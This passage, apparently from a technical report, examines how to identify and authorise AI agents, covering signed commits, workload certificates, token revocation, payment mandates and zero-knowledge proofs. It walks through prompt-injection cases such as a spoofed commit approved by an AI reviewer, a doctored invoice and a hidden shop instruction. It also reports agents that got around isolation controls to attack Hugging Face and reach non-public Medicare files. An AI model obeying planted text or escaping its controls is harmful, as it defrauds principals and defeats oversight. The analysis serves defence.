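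In April 2026, the company Manifold Security fooled an AI code reviewer that relied on the author field. According to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, the team changed the author name and email in Git so that a malicious commit appeared to come from a well-known developer. They then submitted it to a review workflow that used Claude and had instructions to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". The model approved the change without independently verifying it. The test doesn't show how many projects have such a rule, and a conventional script with the same rule would have approved the commit too. Manifold argues that human reviewers might question an unusual change, while models can be fooled consistently.

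People can also mistake forged commits for real ones. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that appears under the name and picture of Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, at an address belonging to the repository actions/checkout. Rauch didn't write it, and nobody merged it. Someone had used Rauch's name and email for a commit in a fork, a separate copy of the repository. GitHub also displays commits from forks at the original repository's address.

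Signed commits could have stopped Manifold's forgery, but only if the workflow had required a valid signature from the named author's own key. Checkmarx, a security vendor, points out that GitHub doesn't flag a missing signature unless the user has turned on "vigilant mode". An attacker could also sign as the committer with their own key while naming the famous developer as author. The workflow would therefore have to compare the signer with the author, and ordinary software should do this before the model sees the request. This check would reject some legitimate commits, because the author and committer are sometimes different people. Linux developers, for example, email changes for others to commit.

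The bigger obstacle is that few people sign. Holtgrave and colleagues studied more than 50,000 critical open-source projects on GitHub and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and only 2.0% had signed all of theirs. In 72.1% of the projects, nobody had ever signed one. A workflow that required signatures would turn away most contributors, possibly including the "legends". Some signed commits also fail the check. Holtgrave's (2025) slides on the study report that about 10% of commits can't be verified because no signing key is known. The slides suggest adding a separate signature for the author and displaying who pushed each commit.

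Even a verified signature doesn't give a commit a unique identifier. Aviatrix, another security vendor, reports that in July 2026 the researcher Jacob Ginesin found a way to copy a signed commit so that the copy has the same content but a different hash and still appears as "Verified" on GitHub. The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub's "Verified" Commit Isn't Unique* explains that a commit's hash also covers the bytes of its signature, so changing those bytes changes the hash. A list that blocks a malicious commit by its hash would miss such a copy, and a record of an agent's work that identifies a commit only by its hash could miss it too.

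Signatures would also not have helped if the famous developer's own coding agent had read planted text and then written the malicious change. The agent could have signed the change with the developer's key, and the workflow would have approved it because the signer matched the author.

### Are agents just ordinary software?

A sceptic could reply that this is familiar, since programs have always acted on untrusted input and companies already control them with permissions and access logs. A commenter on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, similarly argues that the security problem lies in the surrounding software, which lets untrustworthy output trigger sensitive actions. The commenter adds that the same software would be just as dangerous around "echo", a command that only repeats its input. On this view, the remedy is to restrict the output or remove the dangerous capabilities.

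The commenter is right about prevention, because a bank that accepts payments only to known accounts doesn't need to know whether a model, a script or a person wrote the order. Existing logs also cover more of the seven claims than proposals for new evidence sometimes suggest. A bank's access log would typically contain the credential used to send the order, the time, the amount, the account number and the result, which covers most of the claim about the action. The bank's statement is close to a complete record of payments from that account, because every payment from it goes through the bank. The statement wouldn't cover emails the agent sent or payments it made through another bank.

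If the bank also keeps a history of permissions, a log can show that the credential had permission to make payments. It doesn't show that the firm gave the operator that permission for this purpose, or that the operator passed it on to this agent. Wang lists this problem, where records of the activity exist but don't prove what was authorised, among the threats to such systems. Access logs also contain almost nothing about the computation, since the bank never sees the model or its context. With a conventional program, an auditor could often fill that gap by rerunning the signed program on the saved invoice. A model may give a different answer the second time, for reasons explained in the section on proving which model produced an action.

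Whether the remaining gaps matter depends on who has to be convinced. A firm that runs its own agent on its own systems can probably investigate most mistakes from its logs if it also saves the agent's context. In the invoice case, the parties have conflicting interests and little reason to trust one another's logs. Signing the logs as they are written would make later changes detectable if someone outside the company kept a signed copy. Signing would not identify the agent, because the bank's log records only the credential, and the operator may use the same credential for every agent it runs.

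## Credentials that identify a running agent

Suppose the operator in the invoice case runs 40 copies of its agent for the firm, all with the same API key for the bank. If one payment order turns out to be fraudulent, the bank can either block the key and stop all 40 copies, or leave it active and let the copy that read the doctored invoice continue.

### Whose identity?

"The agent's identity" can mean the software, one running instance of it, the operator or the principal. Even specialists do not always distinguish these. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of OAuth at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. OAuth, the usual protocol for giving a program limited access to an account, assigns each client program an identifier, but people have not always been precise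 about whether that identifier refers to the software or to one instance of it.

| Identity | In the invoice case | Who can vouch for it | Typical credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The agent program, in a certain version | The developer | A signature on the artifact |
| Running instance | The copy that read the doctored invoice | The operator, or the machine's processor | A short-lived certificate or token |
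| Operator | The software company | A certification authority, or whoever controls the company's web domain | A certificate, or a public key on the company's domain |
| Principal | The firm | The firm itself, or an identity provider that has checked it | A login, a signed grant or a verifiable credential |

Which of these a service needs depends on what it wants to do. To block one faulty copy, the bank needs to know the instance. To recover money, it needs to know the operator or the principal. A timetable website that receives too many requests may only need to know which operator to complain to. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that a service can sometimes establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

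In *Know Your Agent*, a consultancy's briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) says each request should carry evidence of who runs the agent, which agent is asking, who asked it to act and what that person allowed. The credentials below mostly cover the first two. Evidence of what the person allowed requires further mechanisms, which the next section covers.

### Workload identity

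Large companies had a similar problem before AI agents, because they run thousands of programs that call one another. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs, or workloads, and giving them credentials. With SPIRE, the main software for it, the operator's agent gets its identity like this:

1. The operator registers a rule, for example that any process started from a certain container image, in a certain part of its cluster, is an invoice agent.
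2. When the agent program starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity. It needs no password to do so.
3. The helper asks the operating system and the cluster software which process is calling and what image it came from.
4. If the answers match the rule, the operator's server signs a certificate that ties the name `spiffe://operator.example/invoice-agent` to a new public key.
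5. The helper passes the certificate and the secret key to the program and replaces both before they expire, by default after an hour.

The rule can include the hash of the container image, which connects the running instance to a signed artifact. An outsider must still trust the operator about that connection, because the operator wrote the rule and controls the server, the helper and the operating system. Remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, can replace part of that trust. The section on proving which model produced an action explains this method.

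All 40 copies match the same rule, so by default they all receive the same name. This suits web servers, which are interchangeable. Agents differ in what they have read, so the operator should add an instance identifier, such as a job number, to the name.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many of the tools for running software in clusters, moved SPIFFE to its highest maturity level in 2022, and companies such as Uber use it for conventional services. SPIFFE works best inside one organisation, because the bank can check the operator's certificates only if it has the operator's root key and trusts it. An IETF working group called WIMSE is developing ways to carry workload identity across several systems, for example when an agent's request passes through a gateway to another company's service. Most of its core documents are still working drafts.

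Other proposals put facts about agents directly into X.509 certificates, the format that secure websites use. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) defines fields for an agent's owner, trust level, capabilities and limits on delegation. *AGTP-CERT* (2026) requires a readable label for the agent and the name of its organisation, and recommends a contact email for the responsible principal. *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) ties the agent's key to a natural person as its principal. In the invoice case the principal is a firm, so the firm would apparently have to name one of its employees.

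All three are individual drafts from the summer of 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed these. They also overlap, and certificates issued under one would be of little use to a bank whose software reads another. Even with a common format, a certification authority would have to check each field before signing it. These authorities routinely check that a company exists, but it's much less clear how they would verify an agent's "trust level".

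### Decentralized identifiers

Unlike a certificate, a decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without an authority that both sides trust. The verifier looks up a short document that lists the public keys for the name, and the owner proves control by signing a random challenge with a matching secret key. Some DIDs use a web domain to host the document, while others contain the public key. The W3C made DIDs a standard in 2022.

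A DID shows only that someone controls a key, and an attacker can create a thousand DIDs for free. A DID becomes useful when paired with a verifiable credential. The operator could issue a credential to the agent's DID stating that the operator runs this agent for the firm until Friday. The bank would then check the operator's signature on the credential and the agent's answer to the challenge. The bank still needs an issuer it trusts, but now for the credential instead of the name.

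Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose identifiers derived from public keys. In the simplest version, the identifier is the hash of the key:

```
id = H(pk)
```

A verifier who receives pk can check the match without contacting anyone else. But the hash changes when the owner replaces a lost or stolen key, so a scheme like this needs some record of which key is current. Duda and colleagues, researchers in Grenoble and at Huawei, propose a framework that includes a shared store for verifiable identity bindings. It is also an individual draft. AI agents use DIDs and credentials together mainly in prototypes and pilots.

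### Signed web requests

Most websites will never join an operator's SPIFFE system or look up a DID, but they all receive HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to web servers. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, defines how to sign one. The signer chooses which parts of the request to cover, writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result. For the payment order, the text to be signed might look like this in simplified form:

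```
method:     POST
site:       api.bank.example
path:       /payments
body hash:  H(payment order)
created:    09:12:00
expires:    09:13:00
key:        k17
```

The bank rebuilds this text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if anyone has altered the account number on the way. The expiry time limits how long someone who copies the request can resend it, and a one-time number can let the bank reject any repeat if it records the numbers it has seen.

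The bank also needs to know whose key k17 is. Web Bot Auth, a set of IETF drafts, addresses this for automated visitors to websites. The operator publishes its public keys at a standard location on its domain and names the domain in each request. The service fetches the key and can conclude that whoever controls that domain signed the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025, and Amazon offers signing for agents that browse through its Bedrock service. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, verifies the signatures.

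A Web Bot Auth signature has to cover little more than the site's name and the times the signature was created and expires. That is enough for a website deciding whether to admit a crawler. It would be poor evidence in the invoice case, because someone who intercepted the request could attach the same signature to a different order for the same bank until it expired. A bank should insist that the signature also cover the request's path and body. The domain identifies only the operator, and nothing in the signature identifies the firm. If the operator signs for all its agents with one key, the bank again can't tell the 40 copies apart.

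### One credential from issue to revocation

Suppose the operator gives each copy of the agent a certificate in its own name. Copy 17 starts at 9:00 and receives one that is valid for an hour. It presents the certificate to the bank's authorisation server and gets an access token, which allows it to read supplier records and order payments of up to 2,000 euros each from the firm's account. The token is tied to the agent's key, so a request needs both the token and the key.

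The secret key should never enter the model's context, because an attacker could plant text that gets the model to repeat the key in an email. Commands that the model writes and the agent runs should not be able to reach the key either. SPIRE's helper identifies programs by properties such as their container, so a command that the agent runs inside its own container may be able to request the agent's certificate and key. A safer design runs such commands in a separate sandbox and keeps the key in a signing proxy, a small program outside the sandbox. The model produces a tool call with an account number and an amount, and the proxy signs the call before it is sent.

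An attacker who steers the model can still get payments signed, but each payment has to pass through the proxy, where the operator can log, limit or block it.

**Passing work to a sub-agent.** At 9:10, the agent asks a sub-agent to look up the supplier. If it simply shares its own token and key, the sub-agent can also make payments, and the bank will attribute everything it does to copy 17. With OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, the agent instead presents its token to the authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the sub-agent. The new token might allow only reading supplier records, for five minutes, and name the sub-agent as the party acting. A sound policy requires

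```
rights(child)  ⊆  rights(parent)
expiry(child)  ≤  expiry(parent)
depth(child)   ≤  depth(parent) − 1
```

where depth is the number of further handovers still allowed. The standard leaves it to the server to enforce such rules, so a careless server can issue a sub-agent a token with more rights than its parent's. The limits on delegation in Sharif's certificates would let a service check some of this for itself.

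**Expiry.** If a thief copies a token and its key, the lifetime of the token limits the damage. With r payments per minute, a ceiling of c euros per payment and a lifetime of L minutes, the loss is at most r × c × L. For one payment per minute at the 2,000-euro ceiling:

| Token lifetime | Most payments possible | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 129,600 | 259.2 million euros |
| 24 hours | 1,440 | 2.88 million euros |
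| 1 hour | 60 | 120,000 euros |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 10,000 euros |

If the token is stolen at a random moment in its lifetime, the average loss is half of this. The thief can't take more than the account holds.

The bound assumes that the thief can't renew the token. An attacker who controls the agent itself gets a new token whenever the old one expires, until somebody notices. If detection takes D minutes and the operator then stops renewals, the bound becomes r × c × (D + L). With six hours to detection, an hour-long token allows 840,000 euros in losses and a five-minute token allows 730,000, only 13% less. Faster detection or a daily payment limit would then help far more than a shorter token lifetime. The doctored invoice needed only one payment, which any valid token would have allowed.

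Short token lifetimes also increase the load on the issuing server and make its outages more disruptive. If 1,000 agents use five-minute tokens and renew them halfway through, the server issues nearly seven tokens per second. If it goes down, the first agents stop working after two and a half minutes and the last after five.

**Revocation.** At 9:20, the operator notices that something is wrong with copy 17. Refusing to renew the copy's hour-long token would not stop it until 10:00. The bank can stop it sooner only by checking a status list or asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. If the bank refreshes its copy of the list every 15 minutes, the token may keep working until 9:35. The same list would rarely help with a five-minute token, which usually expires before the bank sees the change. Sharif's certificates contain the addresses for revocation, so a service that has never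 dealt with the operator can find where to check.

If the bank checks only the sub-agent's own token, that token keeps working until it expires, even after the operator revokes the parent agent's token. The bank can prevent this by checking every token in the chain on each request, but this takes more time and requires the bank to know the whole chain.

### A certificate that covers the agent's tools

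These credentials don't change when the agent changes. If copy 17 connected at 9:30 to a new tool that sends files to outside addresses, its certificate would still be valid because its name and key would be the same. A2Auth, a prototype described in a company preprint, is designed to make such a change visible.

The design separates an agent's capabilities (its tools) from its context (everything else it reads). The agent software that assembles the prompt can make this separation, although the model does not. The list of tools changes rarely enough for an issuer to approve it, but the context changes with every request, so a certificate can't usefully specify it.

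The certificate therefore contains a hash of the tool list, along with the agent's model, trust level and validity period:

```
h_cert = SHA-256(canonical(tools when the certificate was issued))
h_now  = SHA-256(canonical(tools now))
```

The canonical form sorts and encodes the list so that the same tools always produce the same hash. Before each call, the software computes h_now and denies access if it differs from h_cert. Adding a tool invalidates the certificate, so the issuer must sign a new one. An agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 new certificates per year, though the issuer can reduce this number by approving a range of versions.

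Checking a certificate takes about 97 microseconds with ordinary signatures. An operator may not want to reveal all its tools to every service, so A2Auth also offers selective disclosure. The agent can prove a statement about its certificate, such as that its model is on an approved list, without revealing the rest. Verifying that proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the ordinary check, but still much less than the seconds a model often takes to answer. In a test with five agents, all the checks and records together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. These figures come from the newest version of the preprint, and earlier versions reported different overheads.

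The developers tried seven attacks on this group of agents, using real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. The certificate checks caught five:

- an agent that had acquired an extra tool
- a tool with altered code
- an agent using a different model from the one in its certificate
- a delegation without a valid chain of certificates
- a delegation that went too deep

The system caught an altered log through its hashes, and caught a forged output by running the model again, a method covered in the section on proving which model produced an action. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%. OAuth alone and conventional monitoring caught none of the seven attacks. The comparison favors A2Auth, because each attack breaks a rule that A2Auth was built to check and the other systems were not. Nine further attacks were automated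 tests of the algorithms, and the developers don't present them as evidence that the system resists real attackers.

The tool hash covers only the name, version and interface of a closed-source tool, so the provider can change what the tool does without changing the hash. For a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the certificate records that the agent has the tool, but not which commands the agent will run. In the invoice case, the hash would have matched because the payment to the attacker used an approved payment tool. Against planted text, A2Auth offers only a record for tracing the attack afterwards.

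The design also assumes that the organisations running the agents are honest. The agent's side computes h_now, so an operator that controls the machine could report the approved list while the agent uses a different one. A2Auth can therefore protect an operator against an agent that quietly gains tools, but it gives less protection to the bank, which has no reason to trust the operator in this dispute.

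### Agents that do not identify themselves

All these credentials require the agent's side to present them. Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that nobody outside could identify at the time.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion into part of its systems. From a log of more than 17,000 events, investigators could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used or whether that model ran on a commercial service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day without realising that its own agents were behind the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first internal alert to 19 July, the link to Hugging Face to 20 July and the public admission to 21 July. For at least four days, neither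 company knew whose agents were responsible.

It took even longer to find out how many agents were involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact with one another between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that only one or two did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators examined. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's cooperation again to learn about other weeks.

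In the other case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal test accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's inquiry would also examine why its own systems had missed the access.

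If each agent instance had signed every request with its own key, certified by OpenAI, both organisations could have identified OpenAI as the operator from their logs. Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it detected the intrusion and counted the keys to estimate the number of agents. The Australian agency wouldn't have depended on OpenAI, which discovered the access 54 days later and wrote to the agency 30 days after that. The agency would still have had to notice the requests, but anyone searching its log for OpenAI's name would have found them.

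Signatures could also have settled some of the disputed facts. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that security researchers question whether the agent needed to hack anything to reach the files. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs by late September. Signed requests covering the path and time, combined with the portal's responses, would show what the agent requested and in what order. Other evidence would still be needed to establish whether it had permission.

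The agents' traffic in the July incident probably would not have carried signatures. OpenAI had set up controls to isolate the agents from the internet, and the agents got around them. An operator has little reason to install a signing proxy for agents that it believes have no outside connection, and a proxy can sign only the traffic that passes through it. A criminal who deliberately runs an agent will leave the signature out or sign with a new key on a newly bought domain.

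A missing signature is informative only if the service expects one. Nearly all visitors to a public statistics portal use ordinary browsers that don't sign requests, so an unsigned request from an agent looks like any other. Requiring signatures from everyone would turn away most of the people the portal is meant to serve. It would do better to require a login for non-public files, which would keep out unknown visitors, whether agents or people. By contrast, a bank's payment API can refuse any order that lacks a signature from a known instance, because every client already needs a credential.

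Many services where people log in to their own accounts fall between these cases. Loosemore points out that an agent may work through the customer's own browser or app, with the same cookies and device signals, so its session may look ordinary to the service. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. For agents that identify themselves, the briefing recommends checking the operator's signature and refusing entry without one. When nothing reveals an agent, the service has to put safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, and a way to undo the action. If the firm's agent had used an employee's banking session to pay the doctored invoice, a confirmation request for the new account might have stopped the payment, as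 long as the request went to the employee's phone and not to the agent.

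## Proof that an action was authorised

A bank that knows exactly which copy of the agent sent a payment order still doesn't know whether the firm allowed that payment. Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorisation decides whether this particular request may go ahead. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, express the gap as two failed implications, here in simplified form:

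```
authenticated(agent)                  ⇏  authorised(request)
delegated(principal, agent, power)    ⇏  authorised(request)
```

Proof of an agent's identity doesn't establish its authority, just as a valid staff badge doesn't entitle its holder to sign cheques. Even if a firm has given an agent the power to pay suppliers, whether a particular payment is permissible can depend on the payee, the circumstances and the version of the policy in force.

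### What an access token leaves out

In the previous section, Copy 17's token allowed it to order payments of up to 2,000 euros each from the firm's account. The token doesn't specify a supplier, invoice or destination account, so it is equally valid for any payment up to that limit. The bank can conclude from the token that somebody granted the agent this power, but not that the firm agreed to send 1,940 euros to the account in the doctored invoice.

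*ZTIP* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, gives a similar example with email. A user's agent gets a token for summarising messages, but planted text then instructs a sub-agent to send all the email to an attacker. If the token's scope includes sending, its signature is still valid for this new purpose. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it for them.

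The firm could ask for a narrower token that names the payee and the amount. The more such details the firm adds, and the more directly it signs them, the closer the token comes to a mandate, which is a signed statement by the principal of what the agent may do.

### A signed mandate, step by step

Two related specifications define mandates for purchases. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The companies have since contributed both specifications to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Its technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, describes the two as a step towards a common foundation. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026.

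AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the other parties to treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, because a language model controls what it sends. The user therefore gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model. Every check on a mandate must also run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses an agent for the rest of its business.

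There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the credential provider (the party that supplies the card or other means of payment), the merchant's payment processor and, if there is one, the payment network. Each mandate can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it authorises one specific purchase.

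The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has an open mandate with a ceiling of $200, a single allowed merchant and a lifetime of one hour. A purchase in the user's absence then works like this:

1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both, authenticates the user, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key. The payment mandate also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, which ties the two together.
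3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket, in the example for $199, and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it is within the user's limits, then starts the payment.
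7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate refers to the same basket. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

No single party performs all the checks on the payment. Put together and simplified, they are:

```
accept  ⇔  Verify(pk_user, open) = 1
        ∧  Verify(pk_agent, closed) = 1     (pk_agent comes from open)
        ∧  closed contains the hash of open
        ∧  payee ∈ allowed payees
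        ∧  min ≤ amount ≤ max
        ∧  transaction_id = H(basket signed by the merchant)
        ∧  neither mandate has expired
```

Open mandates are unnecessary when the user is present, because the user sees the final basket and approves the closed mandates directly. If a merchant can't tell whether a basket meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to review and approve the purchase. UCP, a protocol for the shopping steps around AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's full signed response, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's price and terms.

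Each party sees only the parts of a mandate that it needs. The signed text can replace a sensitive value with a hash of that value and a random string. To reveal the value, the agent sends it with the random string, and the verifier hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the hash in the signed text. A user who allows ten shops can therefore sign one list, and the agent needs to reveal only the shop where it buys.

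The mandate's value as evidence depends on who holds the key that signs it. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign in place of the user if the verifiers trust that provider. The worked example seems to use this option, since the key on the open mandate is named "agent-provider-key-1". Such a signature shows that the provider claims to have the user's approval, which in a dispute between the two is only one party's claim.

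### The layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) organises the signatures in three layers, each of which names the key that signs the next. For a purchase that the agent makes alone, they are:

| Layer | Signer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits, the public key of the user's device | About a year |
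| 2 | User's device | Limits on the purchase and the payment, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final payment for the network and the final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

The third layer has two separately signed parts. The payment network sees the amount and the card, the merchant sees the basket, and a hash in both parts proves that they belong to the same purchase. If the user personally confirms the final basket, there is no third layer. The second layer then contains the actual values, is valid for about 15 minutes and names no agent key.

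With this chain, the network can trace a payment back to a key that the credential provider has linked to the user. That is better evidence of authorisation than a signature by the agent's provider, as long as the secret key stays on the user's device.

Only some of the user's wishes become enforceable limits. According to an IETF draft on another type of limit, the existing ones cover allowed merchants and items for the purchase, and payees, amounts, budgets and repetition for the payment. In one of Mastercard's examples, "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", software can check the price and the shop. Product name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context", so a racket in a child's size could pass every check.

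Limits that span several purchases are harder to enforce because someone has to keep track of the earlier ones. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt has failed. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and the agent is the only party that the specification requires the others to distrust. A credential provider can refuse a mandate it has already seen. If the mandate allows payment through two providers, though, the agent might present it to both, and each would take it for a first use. The same problem affects a shared budget. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a possible remedy from the card industry's standards body, a shared service that tracks the status of each mandate.

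AP2's text is also unclear about the units of its spending limits. The ceiling on a payment must be a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The definition of the budget doesn't state a unit, and its example is 1000.00. A verifier would stop the agent at $10 if it read that figure as cents, or at $1,000 if it read it as dollars.

### How a valid mandate can cover a manipulated choice

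A mandate defines a set of acceptable payments, and the checks show that the agent's payment is in that set, but not why the agent chose it. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for headphones under $200 from any of three shops. A good pair is available for $120, but one shop has hidden an instruction in its product page for models to prefer its $199 pair. If the model obeys, the shop signs a genuine basket, the agent signs a genuine closed mandate, and the user pays $79 more than necessary, while the records show a purchase within the limits the user signed.

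An attacker may also be able to influence the limits themselves. The agent drafts the open mandate, and text planted in a web page it read earlier could make it raise the ceiling or add a fourth shop. The trusted surface would display the altered terms accurately, but the user would have to notice the change before approving them.

Once the user has signed the mandate, planted text can't widen its limits. If the agent tries to pay a shop that isn't on the list, or to spend more than the ceiling, the credential provider or the merchant refuses, even if an attacker has completely misled the model. The main security benefit of mandates is that they limit the damage to the worst payment in S, though they don't change how often attackers mislead the model.

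AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", which is an overstatement for purchases made in the user's absence. The signature in the documentation's example proves only that the user approved a price limit and three shops.

### The doctored invoice under two rules

The firm in the invoice case could replace the agent's broad token with a signed mandate. AP2 would need some adapting, because its initial version supports mainly card payments and bank transfers are on its roadmap. The outcome would depend on how the firm identifies its suppliers. It could choose one of these rules:

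```
Rule A:  the supplier's name is on the approved list
         and the amount is at most 2,000 euros

Rule B:  Rule A holds
         and the account number is on file for that supplier
```

The bank's software receives the order and applies the rule that the firm signed:

| Part of the order | Value | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The real supplier | Pass | Pass |
| Amount | 1,940 euros | Pass | Pass |
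| Account number | The attacker's | Not checked | Fail |
| **Decision** | | **Pay** | **Reject** |

Under Rule A, the firm is in a worse position than it was with the token, because the bank can now present a mandate that the firm signed and that the payment fully satisfies. Who bears the loss is a legal question for a later section. Under Rule B, the bank stops the payment even though the model followed the planted instruction and the agent signed the order.

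AP2's standard rule for payees resembles Rule A. It compares the payee with a list of merchants, each of which has an identifier, a name and optionally a website, but no field for a bank account. The missing field matters less for card purchases, because the merchant's processor normally pays into an account the merchant has registered with it. For a bank transfer, the firm and the bank could agree to use the account number as the identifier. They could also define a new type of rule, which AP2 permits if they specify its name, its fields and how to evaluate it, but the bank's software would have to support that rule.

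The account must be on file for that particular supplier. If the check accepted any approved account, a dishonest supplier with an account on the list could plant text that redirects a competitor's payment to itself, and the order would pass.

The agent must also be unable to edit the file. An agent with permission to update bank details, as in Eftsure's example, could add the attacker's account and then send a payment that satisfies Rule B. A change of account therefore needs separate approval, preferably from an employee who has called the supplier on a number the firm already had.

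### A proof tied to one request

The bank can check Rule B with a simple lookup. Other rules depend on facts that the firm may not want to show the bank, such as how much is left in a project's budget. A zero-knowledge proof can help here, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. (A later section covers such proofs for the computations of a model.)

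Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use one to tie an authorisation to a single request. The verifier sees the public values x, and the agent's side keeps the private values w:

```
public:    x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)
private:   w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

The proof is valid if the prover knows a w such that
  Commit(sk, ρ)  = id     it holds this agent's secret
  H(q)           = h_q    it refers to this request
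  H(c)           = h_c    it refers to these circumstances
  P(attrs, q, c) = 1      the request satisfies policy pid
```

In the invoice case, the request q would be the order to pay 1,940 euros into a certain account. The circumstances c might include the session state or a risk level, and the private attributes attrs might include the remaining budget. The random number ρ helps hide the secret key. The bank would check the proof and confirm that it had not seen the one-time number n before and that the time t was recent.

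The first condition stops another agent from presenting the proof as its own. The second stops an attacker from taking a proof for a harmless payment and attaching it to a different payment. The third stops someone from reusing a proof made under other circumstances, and the fourth ties the proof to the policy.

The prototype implements part of this. It ties a proof to an agent and to a hash of its plan, and checks a policy built into the proof program. It leaves out the circumstances, and because the policy is fixed in the program, the public values don't identify its version. On a desktop computer, generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average over 20 runs, after 62 milliseconds of preparation, and verification took 309 milliseconds. These times include starting the JavaScript runtime for each command, so a continuously running service would probably be faster. The proof was 805 bytes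 long. The measurements come from one small program with 531 constraints, and a more complex policy would take longer to prove. Nobody has independently audited the prototype, and any change to the policy's logic requires a new proof program.

As they stand, the conditions do not tie the private attributes to a party that can vouch for them. If the policy requires a remaining budget of at least 1,940 euros, a dishonest prover could enter 10,000 as the budget and produce a valid proof. A real system would have to prevent this, for example by making the proof also verify the firm's signature on the budget figure.

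Another limit, which Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise, is that a valid proof shows that a request was permissible, but not that the agent's side then carried out the same request. The circumstances can also change between the check and the action. If the bank verifies the proof and executes the order itself, it can close most of this gap by hashing the order it is about to execute and comparing the result with h_q. If a gateway verifies the proof and another system acts, an outsider needs further evidence of what happened, such as remote attestation or a receipt.

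### Certificates of validity

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) focuses on the policy. The firm would write its rule as a logical formula, which a compiler would turn into arithmetic where 0 means true and any positive number means false. The agent's side would then have to prove that the result is 0 before the bank accepted the order.

The translation works piece by piece:

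```
t = t'       becomes   (t − t')²
φ and ψ      becomes   φ + ψ
φ or ψ       becomes   φ × ψ
range check  becomes   0 if the value is in range, otherwise 1
```

No piece can be negative, so a sum is 0 only if both pieces are 0, which matches "and". A product is 0 if either piece is 0, which matches "or".

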